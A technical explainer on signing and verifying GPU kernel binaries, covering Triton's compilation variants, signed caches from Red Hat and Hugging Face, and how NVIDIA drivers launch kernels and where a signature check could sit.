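Triton compiles a separate binary for each combination of argument types, constants and launch options. By default, it also compiles separately for integer arguments that are multiples of 16, because it can use wider memory accesses for them. Triton may therefore run different machine code for a list of 1,024 numbers than for a list of 1,000.

Suppose a company uses the Triton version of `vadd` with three data types on three GPU models, and lets Triton choose among four block sizes and three thread counts. Threads run in groups of 32 called warps. The number of binaries grows as follows:

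| What varies | Choices | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | float32, float16, bfloat16 | 3 |
| List length | Multiple of 16 or not | 6 |
| Block size | 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | 24 |
| Warps per block | 2, 4 or 8 | 72 |
| GPU model | A100, H100 or B200 | 216 |
| Triton version | Current and previous | 432 |

The six-line function can produce up to 432 cubins. The number of distinct cubins may be slightly lower, since two Triton versions could generate identical bytes.

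No single server compiles all of them. On an H100 with one version of Triton, the total is 72, with 12 candidates for each of six combinations of data type and list length. A feature called autotuning compiles the 12 candidates, times them on the GPU and keeps the fastest. All 12 have to run to be timed, so a checker that accepted only the fastest would block autotuning. The fastest candidate depends on measured times and might differ between two servers with the same hardware and software. A signer would have to approve all 12 or choose one in advance.

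Choosing kernel settings in advance may reduce performance. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) studies attention, one of the most compute-intensive operations in a language model. In the study, autotuning explored up to 15 times more configurations and produced GPU kernels that ran up to 2.3 times faster than vendor-optimised implementations. That speedup is a best case, but it explains why developers would be reluctant to accept a short list of approved settings.

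A server can limit how many versions it compiles for different input shapes. By default, vLLM compiles one graph that works for every batch size. For more speed, an operator can list particular sizes, such as 1, 2 and 4, and vLLM compiles extra versions for those. vLLM also uses CUDA graphs, a CUDA feature that records sequences of launches for later replay. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) reports that vLLM usually makes one recording for each power-of-two batch size up to 128, eight in total. These recordings reuse GPU kernels, so they do not imply eight sets of binaries.

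There seems to be no published count of the GPU kernels that a full PyTorch or vLLM run compiles. The nearest figures come from small demonstrations, such as a packaged cache for Triton's vector-addition example, which contains one entry of about 80 kilobytes. A language model probably needs fewer distinct kernels than its size suggests, because its layers repeat the same operations and can share binaries. A designer can measure the total by emptying the Triton, PyTorch and vLLM caches, running a realistic workload and counting the distinct cubins. This count would omit precompiled libraries and anything that FlashInfer or NVRTC produced.

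### Signing each binary in advance

An approver who has read only the Python source cannot have signed these binaries, because the compilers had not yet generated them. One solution is for the operator to run the program on a test machine first, collect the binaries the compilers produce and give them to the approver to sign. The production machine then loads only signed files.

PyTorch has two features that could help, and both tie the compiled result to example inputs. According to PyTorch's documentation, the example inputs to `aot_compile` determine the tensor shapes, data types and devices for which the compiled file is valid. The newer feature, `torch.compiler.precompile`, produces a Python source file and a cache of compiled code. It leaves out the model's weights, so new weights for the same model don't require a new signature. The approver has to sign both the cache and the Python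 file, because both are executable. PyTorch calls the feature a prototype whose file format may change between releases.

Signing in advance also requires a rule for inputs that nobody anticipated, and the strict rule is to refuse them. AWS has a setting for vLLM on its own AI chips that treats a missing cache entry as a fatal error, for operators who must compile everything beforehand. An equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs would have to cover every compiler on the machine. Under such a rule, an unusual request could stop the service, and many operators would rather wait for a compilation.

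### Red Hat's signed Triton cache

The software company Red Hat has built a working version of this idea, called Triton Cache Extensions. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (5 February 2026) describes how Triton loads a cached file without checking its contents. Red Hat is unsure whether an attacker could exploit this to take over a program, but expects that tampering could at least crash the program or corrupt its results.

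Triton lets users replace its cache manager, the component that finds cached files. Red Hat's replacement searches a list of caches in order and can require signatures for some of them. The cache manager returns file names, and other Triton code then opens the files and loads the GPU kernel. Red Hat's replacement therefore checks signatures while preparing the list of names, so a file could be changed after the check but before the load (a time-of-check to time-of-use gap).

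The workflow is as follows:

1. The operator runs the program at small scale so that Triton compiles its GPU kernels, or compiles them ahead of time.
2. Staff test the resulting cache and approve it for production.
3. A script copies the approved files to a separate directory and signs them with a private RSA key.
4. On the production machine, an environment variable selects the new cache manager. A configuration file gives it the directory and the public key.

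Red Hat demonstrated this with Triton's vector-addition example on an AMD GPU. Its engineers signed a copy of the cached GPU kernel, deleted the original and reran the program. No new entry appeared in the ordinary cache, which showed that Triton had used the signed copy. They then replaced one of the signed files with 4,096 random bytes, and the program stopped with the error "Invalid signature".

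They corrupted `add_kernel.amdgcn`, which holds assembly text, rather than `add_kernel.hsaco`, which holds AMD's machine code. The result suggests that the check covers every file in the set, although altering the machine code would have been a more direct test. The mechanism isn't specific to AMD, so it should work the same way for a cubin.

In the demonstration, Red Hat allowed Triton to fall back to JIT compilation. If the signed cache has no entry for a GPU kernel, Triton compiles one and puts it in the ordinary, unsigned cache. A damaged file stops the program, but a deleted file only triggers a new compilation. Changing the source, the options or the data types also triggers one, because the hash no longer matches a signed entry. With this fallback on, the signature protects the approved files but does not prevent unsigned kernels from running.

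The new files cannot be signed at the moment Triton creates them, because Triton writes each file's full path into an index when it compiles. Moving the files to the signed directory means rewriting the index, which would invalidate any earlier signature. This obstacle comes from Triton's file layout, and a version that used relative paths could probably avoid it.

A more serious limitation is that PyTorch and vLLM mostly bypass the check. They take compiled files from Triton and keep them in their own caches, so Red Hat's cache manager acts only when Triton is first invoked. The code for this is in Debian's copy of PyTorch's *triton_bundler.py*. PyTorch records each GPU kernel that Triton compiles and later gathers the compiled files into a bundle. On the next run, PyTorch can restore the bundle without calling the cache manager.

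PyTorch also checks these other caches, but for compatibility. Ulgen's *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile* explains that the PyTorch version, the Triton version and the GPU must match, and mentions no signature. The files are stored in a folder under `/tmp` by default, and operators can also share them between machines through a Redis database. Anyone who can write to that database could presumably supply code to every server that reads from it.

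Research systems are adding more ways for compiled code to reach the GPU. TRIDENT, a compiler built by Liu and colleagues, copies the cubin out of Triton's cache and embeds it in a module that launches it directly. *Foundry* (2026) describes a way to start language-model servers faster by restoring recorded launch sequences together with the compiled binaries. Both make sense for performance, but both would bypass a signature check in Triton's cache manager. A check at the driver's loading calls would be harder to avoid, because the cubins from all these caches pass through the driver.

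An owner can defeat the scheme more easily by unsetting the environment variable or putting a different public key in the configuration file. Red Hat presents the tool only as a guard against accidental corruption and some denial-of-service attacks, which concern the hospital rather than the regulator.

### Signing a whole cache

Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) introduces another tool, Model Cache Vault, which deals with part of the PyTorch and vLLM problem. It packs an entire Triton or vLLM cache into one container image, the standard format for distributing server software. The operator signs the image with Cosign, a widely used signing tool, and verifies it before unpacking the cache on another machine.

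The main attraction of a ready-made cache is a faster start. When Red Hat served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a machine with two AMD GPUs, the cache cut startup time from 112 to 62 seconds. Operators may well adopt signed caches for this reason alone. Red Hat chose caches over strict ahead-of-time compilation so that a server can still compile code itself when no image suits its hardware.

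A related project, GPU Kernel Manager (GKM), distributes these images across Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers managed together, according to its code repository, *GPU-kernel-manager-operator*. Its security document says that GKM uses Cosign to ensure that only trusted, signed cache images enter the cluster. The cluster's administrator sets this policy, so it can restrict the people who submit jobs but not the administrator.

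The signature covers the cache as it arrives. After unpacking, the contents are ordinary files, and vLLM adds more when it compiles something new. A read-only directory would prevent changes to the approved files.

A cache can also return the wrong file, even if its signature is valid. vLLM warns that its cache is not always correct, usually because the cache key leaves out some setting that affects the code. If the approver signs only the binary, the checker can't tell that it belongs to a different configuration. Signing the binary together with its cache key would let the checker detect a file stored under the wrong key, but it would not help if the key itself omits a relevant setting.

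### Letting the compiler vouch for its output

The approver could instead trust a compiler and give it a signing key. The compiler first verifies that someone has approved the source *P*. It then produces the machine code *M* and signs a record of the whole transaction:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*P*) ‖ H(*C*) ‖ *o* ‖ *g* ‖ H(*M*))

Here *C* is the compiler, *o* is the set of options, *g* is the GPU target, and ‖ means concatenation. The loader receives this record with the cubin, hashes the cubin and verifies the signature. It can accept a binary that nobody has seen before, including all 12 candidates in an autotuning run.

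The first step is essential to restrict what runs. Without it, anyone can submit a forbidden program, and an uncompromised compiler will sign the result. The signature would then prove where the machine code came from, but not that anyone had approved the program.

For `torch.compile`, the trusted compiler is a large body of software, including TorchDynamo, TorchInductor, Triton, LLVM and `ptxas`. It normally runs in the same process as the user's Python code, which can replace functions in the libraries it has loaded. Govedič and colleagues explain that vLLM also lets users add their own compiler passes to substitute GPU kernels without editing vLLM's source. A compiler with a signing key would have to run in a separate process or on a separate machine, accept the captured graph as input and refuse custom passes.

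The added delay should be tolerable. Liu and colleagues found that the first call of a simple negation function with `torch.compile` took 0.42 seconds on an H800, the export version of the H100. Signing the code and sending it across a local network would add only a small fraction of that time, and later calls would reuse the result. The server still has to time the autotuning candidates on the production GPU, but it can do so after the trusted compiler has signed them.

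The closest existing example is a repository of GPU kernels run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (July 2026) describes signatures that prove which automated build process produced a kernel. The build runs on GitHub and signs its output with a short-lived key. A verifier checks that the build process and the source repository are both on a trusted list. This protects users if an attacker steals a publisher's password and uploads a malicious file.

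As of July 2026, Hugging Face's `kernels` library did not verify signatures when it loaded a GPU kernel, because Hugging Face wanted more testing first, so users had to run the check themselves. Hugging Face's *kernels verify-signature* documents a command that confirms the signer's identity and compares the files with a signed digest. In the example output, a small kernel named `relu` passes, while version 1 of `flash-attn2`, an attention kernel, has no signature. By default, the library refuses kernels from publishers that are not on its trusted list, but the user can override this with one argument.

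Hugging Face also wants outsiders to be able to repeat a build and compare the bytes, which would reduce the need to trust the build server. Hugging Face's *Security* describes full reproducibility as a goal it is still working towards. The company's tools also support AI agents that write, compile and benchmark GPU kernels in a loop. A person could hardly approve each attempt, so having an automated build sign the binaries is more practical there than signing each one by hand.

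### Signing on the machine itself

The production server could also hold a key and sign each binary right after compiling it. Later runs would verify the signature before reusing the cached file. This would fill the gap left by Red Hat's fallback and detect changes to the cache between runs. It would need no list of expected inputs and no outside service.

A server that signs GPU kernels as it compiles them has to keep its private key available, which is a weakness. Linux has a similar signing facility for kernel modules, the pieces of code that extend the operating system, and the person who builds the system can generate the key. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility* advises destroying the private key after the build or moving it somewhere secure, because malware could otherwise use it to sign modules. The server could keep its key in a separate process or a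 security chip to make it harder to steal, but an attacker who controls the application can still submit malicious code for compilation and receive a valid signature.

A hospital might accept that risk, because an attacker with that much control could already read the application's patient data. A local signature helps a regulator only if the owner cannot use the key freely. The key would have to be in a component that the regulator trusts, and that component would have to refuse unapproved source code. The machine would then contain its own trusted compiler, including all the software that `torch.compile` depends on.

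## Launching a GPU kernel: what the driver writes and what the hardware reads

After loading, the machine code of `vadd` is in GPU memory, whether `nvcc`, Triton or the driver's JIT compiler produced it. To run it, the user-mode driver writes a short launch record that contains the code's address, then signals the GPU. On Linux, it does both by writing to memory that the kernel-mode driver has already mapped into the application's process. An ordinary launch therefore needs no system call, and it normally doesn't involve the GSP either.

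NVIDIA documents only part of this path. Its public hardware documentation consists mostly of class headers, files that name the GPU's commands and registers, according to *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* from Mesa, an open-source graphics driver project. These files do not show what libcuda writes. The best evidence for that comes from captures of its commands. Finn captured them for the vector addition on an RTX 4090. In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) captured complete submissions on an A40, a data centre card from the older Ampere generation.

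### Setting up the channel

A program needs a channel before it can launch anything. At the first GPU call, libcuda requests one from the kernel-mode driver through `ioctl`, a Linux system call for controlling devices. Finn counted 948 `ioctl` calls in one run of the example, almost all for one-time setup.

Some of these requests give the process direct access to the GPU. *Running kernels without CUDA libraries*, a tutorial from Adventures with TinyGrad, makes them by hand on a laptop RTX 3080. The program creates an object for the GPU's user-mode registers, asks the driver to map a 64-kilobyte window of them, and calls `mmap` to make the window appear in its own memory. It can then write to those registers, including the doorbell, as if they were ordinary variables. Despite its title, the tutorial launches its GPU kernel through the CUDA driver, so it demonstrates only the setup.

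The setup also creates the data structures that describe the channel. NVIDIA has published a manual of these structures for Volta, the data centre generation before Turing. Each channel has an instance block, which fits in 4 kilobytes and holds three kinds of information:

- the saved state of the channel's queue
- pointers to the saved state of the GPU's engines
- the address of the page tables, which translate the channel's virtual addresses into physical memory

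The user-mode driver cannot write to the instance block. It gets a small window called USERD, where it can set `GP_PUT` to show how far it has filled the queue. Writes to the other fields in USERD change the memory but have no effect on the GPU.

The kernel-mode driver receives every setup request and forwards resource-management work to the GSP. Either could refuse to create a channel, but creating one doesn't reveal which GPU kernels the process will launch through it.

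A sandbox that intercepts system calls also cannot see GPU kernel launches. gVisor runs Linux applications behind its own substitute for the operating system's kernel, and gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) describes how it forwards their `ioctl` calls to NVIDIA's driver. These calls generally do not carry application data, which applications pass through mapped memory instead. gVisor can filter requests for channels, but the launches bypass it.

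### The launch record

In the CPU half of the example, the line `vadd<<<4096, 256>>>(x, y, sum, count)` launches 4,096 blocks of 256 threads, one thread for each of 1,048,576 pairs of numbers. `nvcc` replaces the line with a call to a small host function, which packs the three list addresses and the length into a buffer. The CUDA runtime looks up that function's GPU kernel and calls `cuLaunchKernel` in libcuda.

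Up to this point, the software can still connect the launch to a name and a loaded file. libcuda then reduces it to numbers in a record called Queue Metadata (QMD). On the RTX 4090, the QMD is 256 bytes long, or 64 words of 4 bytes. Finn describes these contents:

| Content of the QMD | In the example |
|---|---|
| Address of the machine code | `0x74167b272300`, starting at word 48 |
| Number of blocks | 4,096, in word 12 |
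| Threads per block | 256, in word 18 |
| Registers per thread | 16 |
| Shared memory, which the threads of one block use together | `vadd` requests none |
| Address of the constant bank | The bank holds the three list addresses and the length |
| Completion address | The GPU writes a value there when all blocks have finished |

Finn identified the code address by experiment. The CPU could not read the relevant GPU memory, so Finn wrote a small GPU kernel that copies 512 bytes from a given address. Of the addresses in the QMD, only the one at word 48 pointed to the machine code of `vadd`, and all 512 bytes matched. The experiment also shows that an ordinary GPU kernel can read loaded code, which is useful for measuring that code from inside the GPU.

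Finn's explanation of word 48 is less convincing, because on newer GPUs the driver probably writes the full address there itself. Finn says the driver writes a short offset elsewhere in the QMD and the hardware turns it into a full address at launch, which would mean that a checker reading the QMD before launch would not find the address there. But Finn took the field names from a header for Kepler, a 2012 generation, and the layout has changed since. Finn also seems to have read the QMD from the pushbuffer, which the GPU reads but has no reason to modify.

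A checker needs the right QMD layout for each GPU generation. NVK, an open-source driver in Mesa, has to write QMDs itself. Its code change for Ampere, *nvk*, adopts version 3 of the QMD and uses a different launch command. On Blackwell, the layout "changed entirely", according to the slides for *Nouveau NVK Update* (2025), a talk at XDC, the X.Org developers' conference. NVIDIA released the Blackwell headers only after a delay. A third party maintaining a checker might therefore have to wait before supporting a new GPU.

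The code address is also a virtual address, so the channel's page tables determine which code it refers to. Two processes can use the same address for different code, and changing the page tables can make an address refer to different code within the same process.

### From the launch record to the doorbell

The GPU receives commands through the pushbuffer, a region of memory that the driver fills. Each command consists of a register number and a value to write to that register. Commands come in groups, and each group starts with a header word that gives the first register, the number of values and a subchannel, which selects the engine. In an example from Mesa's *Hardware docs*, subchannel 0 belongs to the 3D engine and subchannel 1 to the compute engine.

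For `vadd`, libcuda writes a 268-byte launch command, which consists of one header followed by 66 values. Two of the values give an address for the QMD, and the other 64 are the QMD itself. Finn also found a second launch command in NVIDIA's header files. This command contains only a pointer to a QMD elsewhere in GPU memory. If a program used it, someone inspecting the pushbuffer would have to follow that pointer to find the code address.

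NVIDIA's manual for the user-mode registers lists four steps for submitting work:

1. The driver writes the commands to the pushbuffer.
2. It adds an entry to the GPFIFO, a ring of 8-byte entries that each hold the address and length of a piece of the pushbuffer.
3. It advances `GP_PUT` in USERD to show that the new entry is ready.
4. It writes the channel's identifier to the doorbell.

libcuda performs all four steps with ordinary memory writes. The last write tells the GPU only which channel has new work, and it contains neither a code address nor a command. The GPU ignores the write if the channel doesn't exist. If the channel exists but has no new work, the GPU looks at it and moves on. `cuLaunchKernel` returns once libcuda has rung the doorbell, and the CPU continues while the GPU works.

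This is the Linux path, which most AI servers use. On Windows, the operating system has traditionally submitted GPU work itself, so a checker in the Windows kernel may have more to inspect.

Yan and colleagues and Finn both place the pushbuffer in host memory, so software on the CPU can rewrite a command until the GPU fetches it. They disagree about the GPFIFO queue, which Yan and colleagues found in GPU memory and Finn places in host memory. Yan and colleagues traced the addresses to physical memory, so their finding is probably more reliable for the GPU they tested, but the layout may differ between GPUs and drivers.

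### From the doorbell to the first instruction

The doorbell marks the channel as having work. The GPU keeps a list of channels and serves this one when its turn comes. The pushbuffer engine then reads `GP_PUT`, fetches the new GPFIFO entry and reads the commands it points to. It passes these commands to the compute engine, where the QMD reaches the compute work distributor.

The distributor assigns the 4,096 blocks to the RTX 4090's 128 SMs. Each SM can hold 1,536 threads, which is six blocks of 256, so the GPU runs up to 768 blocks at once and starts others as those finish. Each block consists of eight warps.

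Every warp starts at the code address from the QMD. The SM fetches the instruction at that address through its instruction cache, which holds copies of recently used code. For `vadd`, the first instruction is `MOV R1, c[0x0][0x28]`, which sets up a stack that this small program never uses.

| Step | What acts | What it has access to |
|---|---|---|
| Channel setup | Kernel-mode driver and GSP | The requesting process, the channel and its memory mappings |
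| Launch call | CUDA runtime and libcuda | The GPU kernel's name, the loaded module, the arguments and the launch settings |
| Writing the QMD, commands and GPFIFO entry | libcuda | The same, plus the code's address |
| Updating `GP_PUT` and ringing the doorbell | libcuda | The same |
| Fetching commands | Pushbuffer engine | The channel's state and the command stream |
| Distributing blocks | Compute work distributor | The QMD |
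| Fetching instructions | SM | The instructions at the code address |

The evidence suggests that the GSP never handles a launch, though no public document states this. NVIDIA's four steps include no message to the GSP, and they don't involve the kernel-mode driver, the only software that Gu and colleagues found communicating with the GSP. The GSP or the kernel-mode driver may still become involved after an error, such as a GPU kernel accessing memory that its page tables don't map.

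The documented steps don't include a signature check either. NVIDIA's Volta manual does list checksum fields for the GPFIFO, the pushbuffer and the commands in the channel's saved state. Their names contain "CRC", a type of checksum that detects accidental errors but not deliberate tampering. Protection against tampering requires the HMAC tags used in confidential computing mode.

### Stopping the driver at the doorbell

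Yan and colleagues modified the open kernel-mode driver to stop libcuda whenever it rang the doorbell, so that they could see how libcuda turns CUDA calls into hardware commands. Reading the pushbuffer at regular intervals instead would have missed some submissions and caught others half-written.

libcuda can ring the doorbell without the operating system, but it needs the kernel-mode driver to map the doorbell into its memory first. When it asks for that mapping, the modified driver sets a watchpoint on the address. A watchpoint is a CPU feature that interrupts a program when it accesses a chosen memory location. Each doorbell write now hands control to the operating system, which can inspect the queue before libcuda continues.

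At first, the researchers could not tell which channel had new work, because reading the doorbell register always returned zero. NVIDIA's Volta manual marks it as write-only. They therefore put a shadow page, an ordinary page of host memory, in the doorbell's place. libcuda writes the channel identifier to the shadow page, and the modified driver reads it there and forwards it to the real doorbell after the inspection.

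The modified driver then works backwards from the channel identifier to the commands:

1. It finds the kernel-mode driver's own record of the channel, which gives the locations of USERD and the saved queue state.
2. It reads `GP_PUT` from USERD and the start of the GPFIFO, `GP_BASE`, from the saved state. The newest entry is at `GP_BASE + (GP_PUT − 1) × 8`.
3. It walks the GPU's page tables to translate this virtual address into a physical one, and reads the entry.
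4. It translates the pushbuffer address in the entry in the same way, and reads the commands.
5. It decodes the commands with the help of NVIDIA's headers.

One published trace records a 64-megabyte copy. Its GPFIFO entry, `0x00003e0202600020`, encodes the pushbuffer address `0x202600020` and a length of 15 words. The first nine words contain the source address, the destination address, the number of bytes and the command to start copying. They don't specify what kind of data is being copied, so the same commands could copy a photograph or machine code.

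The method shows that a modified kernel-mode driver can stop every submission from the CPU and find the commands behind it. A security checker would also have to read every waiting GPFIFO entry, not only the newest, because several may be waiting when the doorbell rings. It would also have to guard against changes made after the inspection, because the watchpoint stops only the thread that rang the doorbell, and a hostile application could change the commands from another thread. libcuda has no reason to do that, so the problem did not arise in the study. The study's timings all come from the unmodified driver, so they don't show how much the interception slows a launch.

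They tested only the A40, with CUDA 11.8 and 13.0. They argue that submission works the same way across GPU generations and that other models need only different headers. NVIDIA's Volta manual and Finn's results on the RTX 4090 support this for the basic steps, but not for the QMD's layout.

The researchers wanted to measure the copy hardware without libcuda's overhead, so they located the pushbuffer and GPFIFO in the process's memory, wrote their own commands there and rang the doorbell. The GPU carried out copies that no CUDA call had requested. A kernel launch should work the same way, because the QMD is also only data in the pushbuffer, and a signature check inside `cuLaunchKernel` would miss a kernel launched like this.

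They also found that CUDA copies data to the GPU in two ways. For transfers of 24 kilobytes or more, libcuda gives a copy engine the source and destination addresses. For smaller ones, libcuda puts the data directly into the pushbuffer, and the compute engine writes it to GPU memory. The code of `vadd` is only 512 bytes, so it would easily fit in the pushbuffer. A checker that watched only the copy engines for new code could therefore miss a small GPU kernel.

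### CUDA Graphs

An application can start a series of launches with one call by using a CUDA graph, such as those vLLM records. NVIDIA's driver prepares the graph in advance. `cudaGraphUpload` sends reusable information about it to the GPU, and `cudaGraphLaunch` starts the graph.

Yan and colleagues measured graphs of 1 to 2,000 consecutive launches of the same short GPU kernel, which multiplied a list of numbers by a constant.

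| | CUDA 11.8, 1 launch | CUDA 11.8, 2,000 launches | CUDA 13.0, 1 launch | CUDA 13.0, 2,000 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU time to start the graph | 1.8 µs | 209 µs | 1.9 µs | 5.9 µs |
| Size of the commands | 328 bytes | 45,476 bytes | 340 bytes | 2,216 bytes |
| Doorbell writes | Increase with the length of the graph | | One | One |

The researchers link the faster start in CUDA 13.0 to its smaller command stream and single submission. In CUDA 11.8, time and command size rise together in small steps, which supports the link. CUDA 11.8 also switches repeatedly between writing commands to host memory and writing to the GPU, and each switch probably adds time. For graphs of up to 2,000 launches, it emits commands at an effective rate of 205 megabytes per second, compared with 450 for CUDA 13.0. However, the researchers compared two complete software versions, so other changes may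 have contributed.

The commands that start the graph are too small to hold its launch records, so the driver must have stored most of the launch information earlier. If a QMD takes 256 bytes, as on the RTX 4090, then 2,000 of them take 512,000 bytes. CUDA 13.0 starts the graph with 2,216 bytes, and each extra launch adds about one byte. In CUDA 11.8, each extra launch adds about 23 bytes, which is still far too few for a QMD. The records may be linked together in GPU memory so that one command starts the whole chain, but this is a guess. Yan and colleagues did not try to interpret these commands, because many of the fields have no public documentation.

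A checker at the doorbell would see one submission for all 2,000 launches, with few or no code addresses in it. It could instead inspect the graph when the application prepares or uploads it, but would then have to prevent later changes. CUDA lets applications update a prepared graph between runs, including by replacing the GPU kernel in one of its steps.

### Launches that the GPU starts

A GPU kernel can also start further work without returning to the CPU. CUDA offers three main ways to do this.

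With dynamic parallelism, a running GPU kernel can launch another, using much the same syntax as CPU code does. It can choose the number of blocks and the arguments from results it has just computed. The host handles the first launch but not the later ones. The later kernels' code must still be in GPU memory, so a check at loading can cover them even if a check at the doorbell misses them.

With device graph launch, the application prepares a graph on the CPU and uploads it, and a GPU kernel then starts it. A checker on the host could inspect the graph beforehand, but it wouldn't detect when the graph runs or how often.

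Conditional nodes are steps in a graph that run or repeat depending on a value that a GPU kernel sets. For example, a solver can repeat a group of GPU kernels until its error is small enough. Host software observes the graph start, but the GPU selects which branches to run and how many times to repeat them.

NVIDIA does not publicly document how the GPU submits this work internally. A watchpoint like the one in Yan and colleagues' driver would not detect these launches, because watchpoints react only to CPU accesses. A check that catches them would have to be inside the GPU, at a point that all work passes through on its way to the SMs. That would probably require changing the command processor or the work distributor.

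### What a checker has at launch

Suppose a checker intercepts the launch of `vadd` before the GPU sees it and decodes the QMD correctly. It then has:

- the virtual address where the code starts
- the number of blocks, the threads per block, and the registers and shared memory they need
- the address of the arguments
- the address where the GPU will signal completion
- the channel's identifier, which the kernel-mode driver can connect to a process

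The checker would not have the source code, the PTX, the cubin, the name `vadd` or a signature. Finn's account of the QMD doesn't mention the code's length either, so the checker wouldn't know how many bytes to hash. For a kernel larger than `vadd`, knowing the length might still not be enough, because the kernel can call functions stored elsewhere in memory.

The loader would have to supply the missing information. After verifying a signature, it could record which physical memory holds the approved code and where each GPU kernel starts. At launch, the checker would translate the code address through the page tables and look it up in that record. The lookup would be much faster than verifying a signature at every launch. Verifying a public-key signature on a CPU typically takes tens of microseconds, while CUDA 13.0 needs about 2 microseconds of CPU time to start a graph with one launch,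 and `vadd` runs for about 11 microseconds. But the lookup is only reliable if nobody can write to the approved code or change the page tables after the loader has checked them.

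## Checking signatures in the host driver

NVIDIA could add a signature check to either half of its driver without changing the GPU. The user-mode driver, libcuda, could verify each GPU kernel when an application loads it. The kernel-mode driver could instead stop applications from ringing the doorbell directly and inspect each submission before ringing it for them. Both designs can protect an owner from tampering by others, but neither can restrict an owner who can install a different driver.

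### Verifying code when libcuda loads it

CUDA's loading calls have no argument for a signature, so the signature would have to sit inside the fatbinary or in a separate file. One workable design has four steps:

1. The signer hashes each GPU kernel in the program, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list.
2. When the application calls a loading function, libcuda copies the code and the list into its own buffer. It verifies the list's signature with a public key that NVIDIA or the administrator has installed.
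3. When the program first needs a kernel, libcuda hashes that kernel in the buffer and looks for the hash in the list.
4. If the hash is there, libcuda copies the same bytes to the GPU. Otherwise, the call returns an error.

This order suits lazy loading. libcuda could reject PTX, or it could verify its signature and then trust its own compiler, as long as it also protects the disk cache.

libcuda has more information than any later component, including the kernel's name, the compiler options and the finished machine code. But a list of approved hashes doesn't show which approved kernel belongs at which point in the program. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe a robot that carries several legitimate AI models. An attacker swaps the obstacle detector for another of these models, one that reports "no obstacle" for most inputs, and every hash is still valid.

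The WarpGuard prototype deals with this by recording which instruction in the host program makes each launch. For each instruction, a policy lists the permitted kernel hashes, block counts and thread counts. WarpGuard reports violations to a verifier but doesn't itself block the launch. It also excludes code that programs generate at runtime, so it would need changes to handle `torch.compile`.

WarpGuard hashes the offset and "opcode" of every instruction in a kernel and the functions it can reach. If "opcode" means the operation without its operands, an attacker could change a constant or a register without changing the hash. Hashing the complete instruction bytes would catch these changes.

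This design is weak mainly because libcuda runs inside the application's process. The application can overwrite anything libcuda keeps in memory, including the public key, the verified copy of the code and the instruction that rejects a bad signature. The check therefore works only while the application is neither malicious nor compromised.

The check should add little delay. A CPU core can hash roughly a gigabyte per second, so hashing an 80-kilobyte entry from Triton's cache and verifying its signature would take about a tenth of a millisecond. The check would not delay launches after the first. The larger burden, as with any approval scheme, is getting signatures for newly generated code.

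### Inspecting submissions in the kernel-mode driver

The second design moves the check out of the application's process:

1. When the application asks for access to the doorbell, the kernel-mode driver refuses. It also keeps the GPFIFO and `GP_PUT` out of the application's reach.
2. libcuda prepares its commands in ordinary memory and submits them with a system call.
3. The driver copies the commands to memory that the application can't write to, then decodes the copy.
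4. For each launch, the driver reads the code address from the QMD, translates it into a physical address and looks it up in a record of approved code.
5. If every launch passes, the driver adds the GPFIFO entry, advances `GP_PUT` and rings the doorbell.

If the driver withheld only the doorbell, an application could submit harmless work, wait for the driver to approve it, and then add an unchecked entry to the queue before the GPU reads `GP_PUT`.

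The kernel-mode driver would also have to take over loading so that it can build its record of approved code. At present it has little to do with loading. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that libcuda copies GPU kernels into GPU memory with a copy engine, and calls the kernel-mode driver mainly during initialisation, channel creation and memory cleanup. The kernel-mode driver would instead verify each cubin, copy it to the GPU and map it as read-only for the application's channels.

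Researchers have already built parts of this. The doorbell-interception study shows that a modified driver can stop and decode submissions. Yan and colleagues also cite an earlier system that intercepts command buffers in the operating system so that several tenants can share a GPU. Their own method needed a small change to Linux because slow operations can't run inside a watchpoint handler. NVIDIA could avoid watchpoints by changing libcuda to make the system call.

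This design removes the need to trust libcuda or the application, but the operating system must still be trusted. It also adds a complicated decoder to the operating system. The decoder processes commands that a hostile application may have written, so a bug in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine. The driver would still miss launches that the GPU starts itself, so the check at loading must be sound without relying on the check at launch.

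There seems to be no published measurement of the delay. Suppose that each inspection takes 3 microseconds and that libcuda already needs 2 to prepare a launch. The CPU could then queue one launch every 5 microseconds. `vadd` runs for about 11 microseconds, so the GPU would lose no time. A program whose GPU kernels run for only 2 microseconds would slow from one launch every 2 microseconds to one every 5. CUDA graphs would avoid much of this slowdown, because the driver could do most of its inspection when the application prepares the graph.

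Inspection would slow small copies more. Yan and colleagues report that an 8-byte copy to the GPU takes about 0.47 microseconds, as measured by NVIDIA's profiler. With a 3-microsecond inspection, it would take about seven times as long. The driver couldn't safely skip inspecting copies, because a copy can also carry machine code.

### Which attackers the two designs stop

| Attacker | Check in libcuda | Check in the kernel-mode driver |
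|---|---|---|
| Edits a GPU kernel on disk or in a shared cache | Stopped | Stopped |
| Takes over the application | Not stopped | Can't launch unapproved code directly, but can misuse approved code |
| Has administrator rights on the host | Not stopped | Not stopped, unless the system accepts only signed drivers |
| Owns the machine | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The design in the first row gives useful protection to a hospital that runs its own server. A check in libcuda would also cover more code than Red Hat's signed Triton cache does. If the hospital is worried about flaws in its own application, the kernel-mode design is worth using despite its additional drawbacks.

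If the hospital rents the server, the cloud company's administrators are in the third row. The hospital would then want its driver inside a measured virtual machine that the cloud company can't alter.

From the regulator's point of view, the hospital belongs in the last row of the table. The signature check might still deter a company that fears its auditors, but the auditors would need a way to detect that the driver had changed.

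### How replaceable the driver is

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel-mode driver since 2022. Yan and colleagues built modified versions of two releases, 520.61.07 and 580.105.08. NVIDIA's closed-source libcuda ran on both, so it evidently didn't require an unaltered kernel-mode driver. NVIDIA could add such a requirement, but libcuda would then be checking a component more privileged than itself.

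Several open-source projects also do libcuda's job. They exist for ordinary reasons, such as supporting more hardware or avoiding a dependence on closed software.

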